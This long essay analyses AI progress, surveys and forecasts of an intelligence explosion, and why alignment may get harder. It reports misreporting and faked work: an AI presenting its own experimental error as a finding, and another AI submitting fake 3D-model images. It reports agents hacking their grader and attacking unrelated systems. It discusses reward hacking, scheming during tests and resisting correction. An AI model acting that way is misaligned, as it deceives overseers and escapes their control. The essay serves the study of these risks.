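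An agent that scores 65% or 70% is also less useful than the score suggests. If an agent completes 69.6% of its workdays and the days are independent, it gets through a five-day week without a failure only 16% of the time. Hong and colleagues write that a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task in Epoch AI's test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two newer models didn't meet that standard either, although they lead Epoch AI's capability index.

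One failure is especially relevant to AI research. Epoch AI asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models' abilities. A human researcher might make the first mistake, but would probably investigate such a strange result before reporting it.

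The Remote Labor Index also shows that success at software doesn't reliably carry over to other work. Its median project takes a professional 11.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, so if success depended only on task length, it should have completed about half of the projects, but it completed about 4%. Forecasters who treat the time horizon as a general measure of how long AI can work are therefore mistaken.

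AI can't yet judge this kind of work reliably either. When the organisers tried replacing the human reviewers with AI, it ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a reviewer could catch only by opening the model itself. This matters for future progress because companies have improved models fastest where they can score answers automatically. If the automatic reviewer is as easy to fool as the client, training models on its scores could make their fakes more convincing.

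The best reply to these doubts is that scores are rising fast. When the Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, the figure was 16.1%. The odds of success rose from about 1:39 to about 1:5, a factor of 7.5. If they rose by the same factor over the following eight months, AI would complete about 59% of the projects by March 2027.

This projection may be too high, because part of the rise came from better conditions rather than a better model. The newer agents had a second AI that criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and Claude Fable 5 could spend $150 on each project while the other new models had $50. The test also covered only 218 of the projects, because American export controls interrupted it. Counting the missing projects as failures would lower the score to 14.6%. However, a company automating its work would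 also use a critic and a generous budget.

AI can also suddenly become good enough to do a particular task. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates it.

AI may for now be only "almost" at human level in the parts of a job that people are paid for. The business professor Ethan Mollick uses that word in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), which defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. Mollick finds that AI still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, though no longer because of simple errors or invented facts. EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work but published no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, its own test of such work.

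### From invention to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their case on how slowly people adopt new technology rather than on anything AI lacks. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electricity and the internet. After somebody invents a method, others have to turn it into products, and organisations have to change how they work before they gain much. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and train their staff. For similar reasons, they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, and adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are strict.

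So far the economy has changed more slowly than benchmark scores, as they predicted. But Hong and colleagues offer another explanation, that a person still has to find and fix the faults in work that meets 65% of the criteria. If institutions are the obstacle, adoption will stay slow even after AI does acceptable work, but if quality is the obstacle, adoption will jump task by task, as it did with Epoch AI's charts. Both explanations are probably partly true, and a hospital will presumably move more slowly than a research institute with a few dozen employees.

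The essay also questions whether AI could become far better than people at some important tasks, because those tasks leave little room for improvement. It predicts, for example, that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has since raised about three times as much as professional fundraisers in written conversations, where donors gave away part of a £1 bonus. That is a very mild case of acting against one's interests, so the result makes the prediction look less likely to hold but doesn't refute it.

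Slow adoption is better evidence of when AI will change the world than of when human-level AI will exist. It is an especially weak reason to doubt recursive self-improvement, which only requires the handful of companies that make AI to adopt it. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be automated before most other work because it is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's. Once AI research is automated, the argument from slow institutions applies again. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology in general very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval take time.

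### Doubting the date and doubting the takeoff

The philosopher Dan Williams takes a middle position in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He describes a "superintelligence perspective" with three parts: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Sceptics whom Williams calls "responsible" accept the direction of change in each part but doubt the claimed speed and scale. They expect slower self-improvement, a more uneven and less powerful superintelligence, and more gradual change. They don't dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete or claim that progress is about to stop.

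The sceptics' first reason is that claims about enormous, imminent change are usually wrong, so believing one requires unusually good evidence. This is sensible, but the same caution recently led good forecasters to underestimate AI progress. Williams notes that in 2022, a group with excellent forecasting records gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025. One miss doesn't discredit a method, and anyone equally cautious about driverless cars in 2015 would have forecast well. But Williams concludes that none of the sceptical arguments is decisive, so sceptics have to plan for the possibility that they are wrong.

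The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligent AI. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, tried to support a similar view with data, but a year later the data look much worse for it. El Louadi wrote that AI progress had been smooth, with no sign of acceleration, but METR has since found that Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in speed. El Louadi also argued that research was running into diminishing returns, because yearly gains on a popular test of general knowledge had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But models were getting close to the test's maximum score of 100%, so the gains had to shrink. The paper's central claim, that no AI has ever sustained its own improvement without people, is still true.

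El Louadi's argument is about the takeoff, while most of LeCun's and Sutton's arguments are about whether language models can reach human level. People can hold either doubt without the other. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI but expects a very fast takeoff once someone discovers a better, more brain-like method. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept human-level AI on many tests within a few years and still expect decades of gradual change.

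A reason to expect human-level AI later can also be a reason to expect superintelligence to follow it sooner. Suppose AI becomes superhuman at nearly everything but can't learn on the job, and it takes until 2040 to solve that problem. AI would then reach human level in 2040, much later than companies expect, but superintelligence might follow within weeks because AI would already be superhuman at nearly everything else. If AI instead lags people in a hundred unrelated ways, each needing its own data and fix, human-level AI would come late and the gap before superintelligence could also be long.

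Poor judgement in open-ended work could delay both human-level AI and superintelligence, because choosing experiments and interpreting their results is a large part of AI research. The evidence on AI's judgement is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would work, or which next step was worth taking. But in those studies the AI chose between options that somebody had already written down. In its failed pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra needed to suspect that a surprising result might be its own mistake. A company with a million automated researchers would need them to be able to do the same.

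## What surveys and forecasts say

People who know all this evidence still disagree about how long a takeoff would last. Their opinions are weaker evidence than measurements, but an experienced researcher's guess can draw on things no model includes, such as years of seeing promising ideas fail. How reliable a guess is depends on who made it and exactly what question they were answering.

### What AI researchers expect after human-level AI

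In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom ran one of the first surveys to ask how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI, and 170 of the 549 experts contacted responded (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI able to do most jobs at least as well as a typical person would exist by 2040 to 2050. The median respondent also gave a 10% chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of such AI existing, and a 75% chance within 30 years.

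AI Impacts has run a larger survey four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results of the 2023 round, in which 2,778 people responded, about 15% of those contacted. All had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so only about 300 people answered each question about an intelligence explosion.

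Those questions assume "high-level machine intelligence" has been reached, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. One question presents the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, its improvements will speed up technology, including AI itself, and progress could be more than ten times as fast within five years. Respondents rated how likely this argument was to be broadly correct. Others estimated what would have happened 2 and 30 years after high-level machine intelligence.

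| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive technological progress after 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress after 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans after 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans after 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The answers about AI "vastly better than humans" at all professions come closest to a forecast of the takeoff. They count the years from when machines can do every task better than human workers. If the chance rises evenly from 10% after 2 years to 60% after 30, it reaches 50% after about 24 years. That is a very long gap, because the machines at the starting point would already be superintelligent by some definitions.

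This is hard to reconcile with the even odds that researchers gave the explosion argument, because a few years of progress at ten times the usual speed would equal decades of ordinary progress. The answers don't strictly contradict each other, since the argument is about technology in general and different people answered each question, but they don't seem to reflect a single worked-out view. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median researcher didn't expect an intelligence explosion but thought it was a serious possibility.

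Oddly, the answers also hardly changed in seven years. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047, but their views about what would happen afterwards stayed the same. Perhaps they rightly treated the two questions as separate, or perhaps many of them had never thought about the second question and picked a round number.

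One survey answer suggests respondents weren't thinking much about recursive self-improvement. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, ahead of science and healthcare. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research last has little reason to expect a fast takeoff, because nearly all other work would already be automated. Programming and mathematics have instead been among the first skills in which AI caught up with people.

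### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI by asking some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The dates are 69 years apart, even though they should be close because an occupation consists of tasks. The surveys of 2016 and 2022 found a similar gap.

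The order of the questions may explain part of this. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thought of a job that would take especially long to automate. Picturing a surgeon at work may make full automation seem further away than an abstract phrase like "every task" does.

Forecasts depend even on whether people are asked for a year or a probability. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents when the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach a given level, such as 50%, and asked the other half how likely it was within a given period, such as 20 years. The first group put it 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away.

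The dates also depend on statistical choices. Each person supplied only three points, so the researchers had to fit a curve through them and average everyone's curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement. These choices matter most for distant dates, because the questions that specified a number of years usually stopped at 50. If a respondent thought full automation would probably take longer than that, the fitted curve determined how much longer. The date of 2116 therefore comes partly from the fitted curves rather than from respondents' answers.

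The 2025 journal version of the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues includes a third estimate. They asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, then extended that pace into the future. The median area would reach human level in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 years for all occupations, so the all-tasks date of 2047 looks like the better summary of what researchers believed in 2023.

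In a survey for the 2025 presidential panel of AAAI, a leading association of AI researchers, about three-quarters of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a method rather than a date, though people often cite the result as evidence that experts don't expect AGI soon. A researcher who expects AGI in 2030 from current approaches plus one new idea would also have answered "unlikely". The result is even weaker evidence about the takeoff, because automated researchers could look for the missing idea too.

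### A panel that answers every month

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, set up a panel (LEAP) that answers questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's purpose as mapping the full range of views. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports second-round responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included 63 computer scientists and 57 people from industry, but also 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks, so most of them don't build AI.

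The median expert on this panel expects AI to become a "technology of the century" by 2040. That would be a big change by ordinary standards, but much smaller than the change superintelligence would bring. This expert therefore seems to think either that superintelligence won't exist by 2040, or that it will take a long time to affect the rest of society.

The experts disagree widely, and a median hides this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports their forecasts of whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the probability at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

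The panel's best-known result came from a badly designed question. The Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and reported that the average expert gave the rapid one a 23% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a forum post, quotes the actual question, which asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, rather than how likely each scenario was.

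Two panelists can both answer 23% while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. One might think there is a 23% chance that AI will advance so obviously fast that every colleague picks "rapid", and that otherwise none will. The other might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of colleagues to exaggerate it and pick "rapid". Readers therefore cannot work out from the answers how likely panelists think rapid progress is. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Institute accepted this criticism and rewrote the result in the terms of the original question.

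Rewording can't fix another of the forum post's objections, that even the "slow" scenario is extremely aggressive. Anyone who expected less progress than that still had to predict how colleagues would choose among the three scenarios, and reading about two faster ones may have made the slow one seem cautious.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Surveys rarely show why people answer as they do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

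Most of the 25 researchers described the same path. AI would first speed up programming, then handle parts of research under human direction, and finally run whole research projects. One company researcher thought that a model that was really good at coding would already be most of the way to being good at AI research. The researchers disagreed about what would happen after that, with those at companies generally taking explosive growth more seriously than academics did. Even so, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

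That 80% isn't an estimate of what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. They found some by searching for papers with phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", and others through personal recommendations. They looked for critics as well as supporters, but people who dismiss the whole subject are unlikely to have written about it or to spend an hour discussing it.

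They defined an intelligence explosion as a process that eventually sustains itself without human intervention, which is more demanding than the tenfold speed-up in the AI Impacts question. Their definition of a system for automating AI research was looser and included any AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to building leading models. By late 2026, Claude and OpenAI's agents arguably met that definition, though people still directed the work.

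Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep for their own use any models that can speed up AI research, and only a fifth expected a public release. Participants reasoned that selling such a model would help competitors and use up chips that the company could use for its own research. If they are right, the public benchmarks available to outside forecasters will lag further behind the best AI just when a takeoff begins.

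### How AI 2027 and its successor work

The most detailed forecast of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company month by month. The company has superhuman AI programmers by March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher a few months later, and superintelligence around the end of the year.

To estimate the speed of the takeoff, the forecasters guessed how long each step would take people alone, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work. For example, they thought people would need about 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to an AI far better than any human at AI research. In the story, AI makes research about 25 times as fast at the start of this step and 250 times as fast at the end, so the 19 years of work take about three months. The 19 years and the speedups are both guesses. If the work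 needed 40 years and AI made it only 10 times as fast, the step would take four years.

*AI 2027* describes the course of events its authors thought most likely, which is different from a date by which they thought superintelligence would probably arrive. If a forecaster gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a smaller chance in each later year, 2027 is the most likely single year, even though superintelligence will probably arrive later. Many readers missed this distinction, and the title added to the confusion.

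In December 2025, the group replaced the calculation with the AI Futures Model, a simulation in three stages. The first stage extrapolates METR's time horizon to estimate when AI will automate programming, which the AI Futures Project defines as the point when a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the second stage, AI gets better at research taste until it becomes a SAR. In the third, automated researchers improve their successors until one is superintelligent. In all three stages, the pace of software progress depends on programming labour, experiment compute and research taste, and better software feeds back into the process. Each forecaster chooses a range for every input, and the model runs thousands of times with values from those ranges.

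Small changes to an input can move the dates a lot. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. If automating programming requires ten more doublings, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings it forward by 15 months.

### From 65% of the pace to a SAR in 2027

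The group has revised its forecasts in both directions. Its December 2025 model put the automation of programming about three years later than its earlier model had, mainly because the group now assumed that AI would speed up research less before fully automating it. The group then compared real events with the scenario in *AI 2027* and found that they were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A later check gave about 75%.

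The scenario covers the 32 months from its publication to the end of 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same events would take 49 months and end in the spring of 2029. At 75%, they would end in late 2028. If the pace stayed constant, the scenario, which many people had dismissed as science fiction, would have set its final events a year or so too early. Nobody could check its account of the takeoff itself.

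METR then published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the research speed-up it attributes to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. This is consistent with the 75% figure, which averages many kinds of progress, such as benchmark scores and revenue. But the research speed-up matters most for a takeoff, and the group had lowered its forecast for it in 2025. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive, the model's probability of a speed-up this large by November 2026 was below 4%.

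The group responded by trying several other methods.

| Method | When a SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI leads or automates | late 2027 |
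| Exponential trend in the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

Everyone in the group now thinks a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given even odds to a SAR arriving before 2029, and the others had expected it later. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

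The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them rely on METR's assessment or on figures from Anthropic. An error in either would move most of the dates together. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic sped up partly because it gave its researchers more chips. If so, AI contributed less to the speedup than assumed, and the dates are too early.

The February date deserves the least trust. To get it, the group discarded every run that didn't reproduce METR's estimate, which would have left fewer than 400 of the 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's inputs. This is the right way to update a model if its structure is correct. But METR's estimate had less than a 4% chance under the model, so the structure may be wrong, and the remaining runs may have matched for the wrong reasons. When the group also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the forecast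 date moved later. Lifland and colleagues call their search for the cause of the model's error highly preliminary.

The group forecasts that a SAR will probably arrive during 2027 and gives TED-AI about even odds of arriving by the end of that year. This implies that the group expects a takeoff in which AI goes from automating AI research to matching top experts at everything within months. Its model handles that step only very roughly.

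### What individual forecasters say

By November 2026, such dates had spread well beyond specialists. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) told readers of the American military news site Defense One that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, puts it at about 20%. Erdil used to be one of the best-informed defenders of the view that human-level AI was decades away, so 20% within about two years is a remarkably high estimate from him. The two still disagree substantially, but anyone deciding whether to prepare would probably do much the same at 20% as at 50%.

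Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has moved away from expecting a gradual takeoff. In 2018 he gave the gradual view its most precise form, which was that the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. It would have to grow about 19% a year for those four years, compared with about 3% now, so everyone would notice something extraordinary happening before the most extreme changes began. If a SAR arrives in 2027, there won't have been time for those four years of growth.

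Two founders of Google DeepMind have forecast when human-level AI will arrive, though these forecasts don't cover how soon superintelligence would follow. Shane Legg puts the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. They define AGI differently. Legg's minimal AGI is roughly an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, while Hassabis requires the full range of human abilities and has proposed testing whether an AI that knows only the physics of 1911 could discover general relativity. An AI that passed that test would already be close to superintelligence, so superintelligence would follow Hassabis's AGI sooner than Legg's.

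Legg's forecast has changed unusually little. In 2011, when few researchers would give a date, he was already predicting human-level AI around 2028.

### Track records

No takeoff has happened yet, so nobody has a track record of predicting one. Forecasters do have track records on recent AI progress, and most underestimated it. In 2023, respondents to the AI Impacts survey expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that a year later, more than a thousand AI researchers gave an even later median date of about 2054. AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, and Alpöge used Claude to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

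*The case for AGI by 2030* notes that the researchers surveyed in 2023 thought AI wouldn't manage simple Python programming until 2025, even though it could probably do it already. Researchers can publish a paper on one kind of neural network without keeping up with what the best language models can do.

Todd scored several groups' forecasts for the 18 months up to October 2026, including Todd's own for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists predicted. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, along with the public, underestimated AI the most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*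 underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Company leaders' predictions were more accurate than their reputation suggests. They were usually too optimistic, but only slightly. What they promised within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen months. Forecasters of all kinds were right that AI would have little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

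Todd admits to two mistakes. One was overlooking that scores tend to multiply early in a benchmark's life, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. The other was giving too little weight to the faster progress that began in 2024. Unsure whether it would last, Todd often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Researchers' predictions haven't always been too late. Grace and colleagues repeated 18 of the 2016 survey's questions about particular tasks, and by 2023 respondents had moved 15 of the dates later. A forecaster who moved every expert's date earlier would have done badly in those years.

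Accuracy at predicting benchmarks is also a poor guide to whose view of the takeoff to trust. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions for 2025 from 421 people around the start of that year. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median predictions were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. The respondents were bullish, with a median date of 2030 for AI better than people at every cognitive task. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that those who expected such AI by 2030 predicted 2025 progress about as well as those who expected it later.

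Benchmark scores can't settle the disagreement between people like Lifland and Erdil, who could agree about next year's scores and still disagree about what would follow from them. One person thinks an AI with those scores could soon run a research programme, while another thinks it would still lack many abilities that the benchmarks don't measure.

A 2022 exchange of forecasts comes a little closer to testing views on the takeoff. Christiano, who then expected gradual progress, gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky, who expected a sudden takeoff, gave it at least 16%. Neither expected it to happen, but AI succeeded in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by about two to one, which is weak evidence.

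### Who answers

AI Impacts tried to avoid surveying only people who worry about AI. Its *FAQ* explains that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that respondents were paid. About 10% of respondents said that the effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, so they can't have moved the medians far. AI Impacts did find that people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond. They expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a perfectly representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

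Forecasts by named individuals are prone to selection bias. People who spend years modeling an intelligence explosion mostly started because they thought one was likely enough to worry about, while those who find the idea absurd seldom publish a probability. An average of published takeoff forecasts would therefore overstate how likely informed people think an intelligence explosion is, though it could still be a good forecast.

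The 1,171 AI company staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) were also self-selected. They wrote that there is "a real risk" of AI development accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control it, but a petition can't show how many colleagues read it and disagreed. More representative surveys may also show growing support for slower development. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, about 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys worded the question differently, so the size of the change is uncertain.

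Company staff have seen models that the public hasn't, and many also own shares that gain value when people expect rapid progress. Either could explain why the company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed took an intelligence explosion more seriously than the academics did. Company leaders' predictions were closer to the truth than outsiders' in Todd's scoring, which suggests that inside knowledge has mattered more than hype so far. But those predictions were mostly about the next product or benchmark, and companies can already see early results for these but not for a takeoff.

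## Why alignment would become harder as capability rises

Under the shortest forecasts, companies would have only a year or two to learn how to align a superintelligence. Today's methods rely on people to judge what an AI does and retrain it when it does the wrong thing. Both judging and retraining would probably get harder as AI becomes more capable, though some of the reasons to expect this are stronger than others.

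### Rewarding what looks right

Companies teach a language model how to behave largely by scoring its answers. In the best-known method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and training adjusts the first model until the second gives it high scores. This rewards whatever the judges like, which matches good work only if the judges can recognise it.

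Suppose an AI in training can honestly report that an experiment failed, which earns 3 points out of 10, or fake a success, which earns 9 points if the reviewers believe it and none if they don't. Faking earns more on average whenever the reviewers catch fewer than two-thirds of the fakes. Training would push the AI towards faking, even though its developers don't want that. Reviewers will catch fewer fakes as the work becomes more advanced. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to do things "we couldn't even begin to understand". Reviewers would then have to judge mostly by appearances.

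People can often check work they couldn't have done, but two common ways of checking don't suit alignment. The first is to have computers check every step, as they did for the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians don't yet fully understand. No program can verify that an AI has good aims, partly because nobody has written down precisely what good aims are. The second is to judge by results, as when someone who can't follow a chess program's moves sees that it won. The results of bad aims may not appear until the AI has a chance to act on them. Researchers therefore work on scalable oversight, methods that let weaker judges supervise more capable systems, for example by having one AI look for flaws in another's work.

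Even a very accurate measure of success can fail if an AI searches hard enough for errors in it. Suppose a company has its AI write many answers to the same problem, then keeps the one an automatic grader scores highest. For nearly all the answers, true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 90, and the grader measures it perfectly. But one answer in a thousand is worthless and contains a trick that makes the grader give it 100.

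| Answers to choose from | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 |
| 10 | 82 | 81 |
| 100 | 90 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 33 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 |

A company might have an AI write several answers to a question and use a grader to pick the best one. The grader is right about 99.9% of answers, but the rest contain a trick that earns a bad answer a top score. Choosing from ten answers helps a lot. Choosing from a thousand produces the highest scores but a worse result than taking the first answer, because at least one of the thousand probably contains the trick.

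*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a similar case that has already happened. In the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the grader that was evaluating them.

Companies can repair a grader once they notice a trick. If repairs made tricks a thousand times rarer, choosing from 10,000 answers would go wrong only about 1% of the time. The grader can therefore be imperfect, as long as people notice the tricks and improve it about as fast as the search for its errors improves.

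Capable models also understand people's intentions much better than the literal-minded machines in older stories about AI. A current model asked to make people smile wouldn't interpret that as a request to paralyse their face muscles. This is a good answer to the fear that AI will misunderstand its instructions, but a weaker one to the problem with rewards. An AI that understands people well can also predict what will impress a reviewer, and it could use that ability either to do the work well or to make poor work look good.

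### Why an AI might resist correction

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different aims would share some reasons to stop people from changing those aims, which would make bad aims more dangerous. Bostrom developed the argument in his 2014 book. Whether an AI is trying to raise a company's profits or prove theorems, it will usually do better with more money and computers, and it will do worse at that task if somebody switches it off or gives it a different aim. Bostrom added that greater intelligence wouldn't correct a bad aim, because intelligence helps a system achieve its aims but doesn't determine what they should be.

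LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador replied in 2019 that people seek power because evolution gave them the drive to, but AI didn't evolve. They may be right about the drive, but Omohundro's argument requires only that an AI can plan. According to Amodei, the agents in the Hugging Face incident were willing to sacrifice themselves for the success of the group. This is a sensible plan for an agent if others will carry on its work, though an animal with a survival instinct wouldn't behave that way.

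A better reply is that training shapes an AI's aims, so they aren't a random sample of all possible aims. A language model starts by learning from human writing, and its developers then train it to be helpful and to accept correction. Its aims can also be modest, and an AI whose only aim is to finish today's task has little to gain from acquiring computers. The argument is strongest for AI that aims at results far in the future, and companies are training agents to do longer and longer tasks.

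Whether it makes sense for an AI to resist also depends on its chance of success. A weak AI that resisted would fail and its developers would retrain it, but a much stronger AI with the same aims might succeed. Cooperation from today's systems is therefore only limited evidence of how more capable ones would behave.

### Good behaviour in tests

An AI whose goals differed from its developers' would have a reason to behave well while they were watching, because they would retrain it if it misbehaved. Researchers call this strategy scheming, and it makes good test results hard to interpret.

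Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new AI has a dangerous hidden aim. If an AI with such an aim would misbehave in 5% of tests, and an aligned one never would, 100 clean tests reduce the chance to less than 0.1%. But if the AI recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, the chance stays at 10% however many tests it passes. If it recognises 98% of them, 100 clean tests reduce the chance only to about 9%. More capable systems will probably be better at telling tests from real work, so the same tests will become less informative.

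Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from records of real work. They can also examine and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a human brain. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope emphasised this advantage in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". The advantage is real, but researchers can so far interpret only part of what they find inside a model. Belrose and Pope also argued that training adjusts all of a model's numbers at once, so it would tend to remove any elaborate scheming that didn't help the model score well. However, scheming that did help the model score well would survive training.

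Testing is difficult even without scheming. Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures, and companies can do the same with AI as long as they can shut down a system that misbehaves. Yudkowsky has long argued that this stops working with the first AI able to overpower people, because if it fails, people may no longer be able to fix it. The company that builds it will have tried its safety methods only on weaker systems, and it can't safely give an AI a real chance to take over to see what it does.

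This is less worrying if each AI is only slightly more capable than the last, because methods that worked on one will probably work on the next. Training often generalises well. OpenAI found in 2022 that a model it had trained to follow instructions almost entirely in English also followed them in other languages. Amodei thinks that studying alignment on the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". By the same reasoning, though, today's models may be too weak for researchers to learn much about a superintelligence from them.

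A fast takeoff makes this problem worse. Ord notes that recursive self-improvement could make each new model a larger jump from the previous one, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

### When AI builds its successor

If each AI does most of the work of building the next, a flaw in one generation can pass to all the later ones. Suppose each handover from one generation to the next has a 98% chance of preserving good aims, independently of the others. The chance that good aims survive 20 handovers is then 0.98^20, or about 67%. To raise that to 90%, each handover would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

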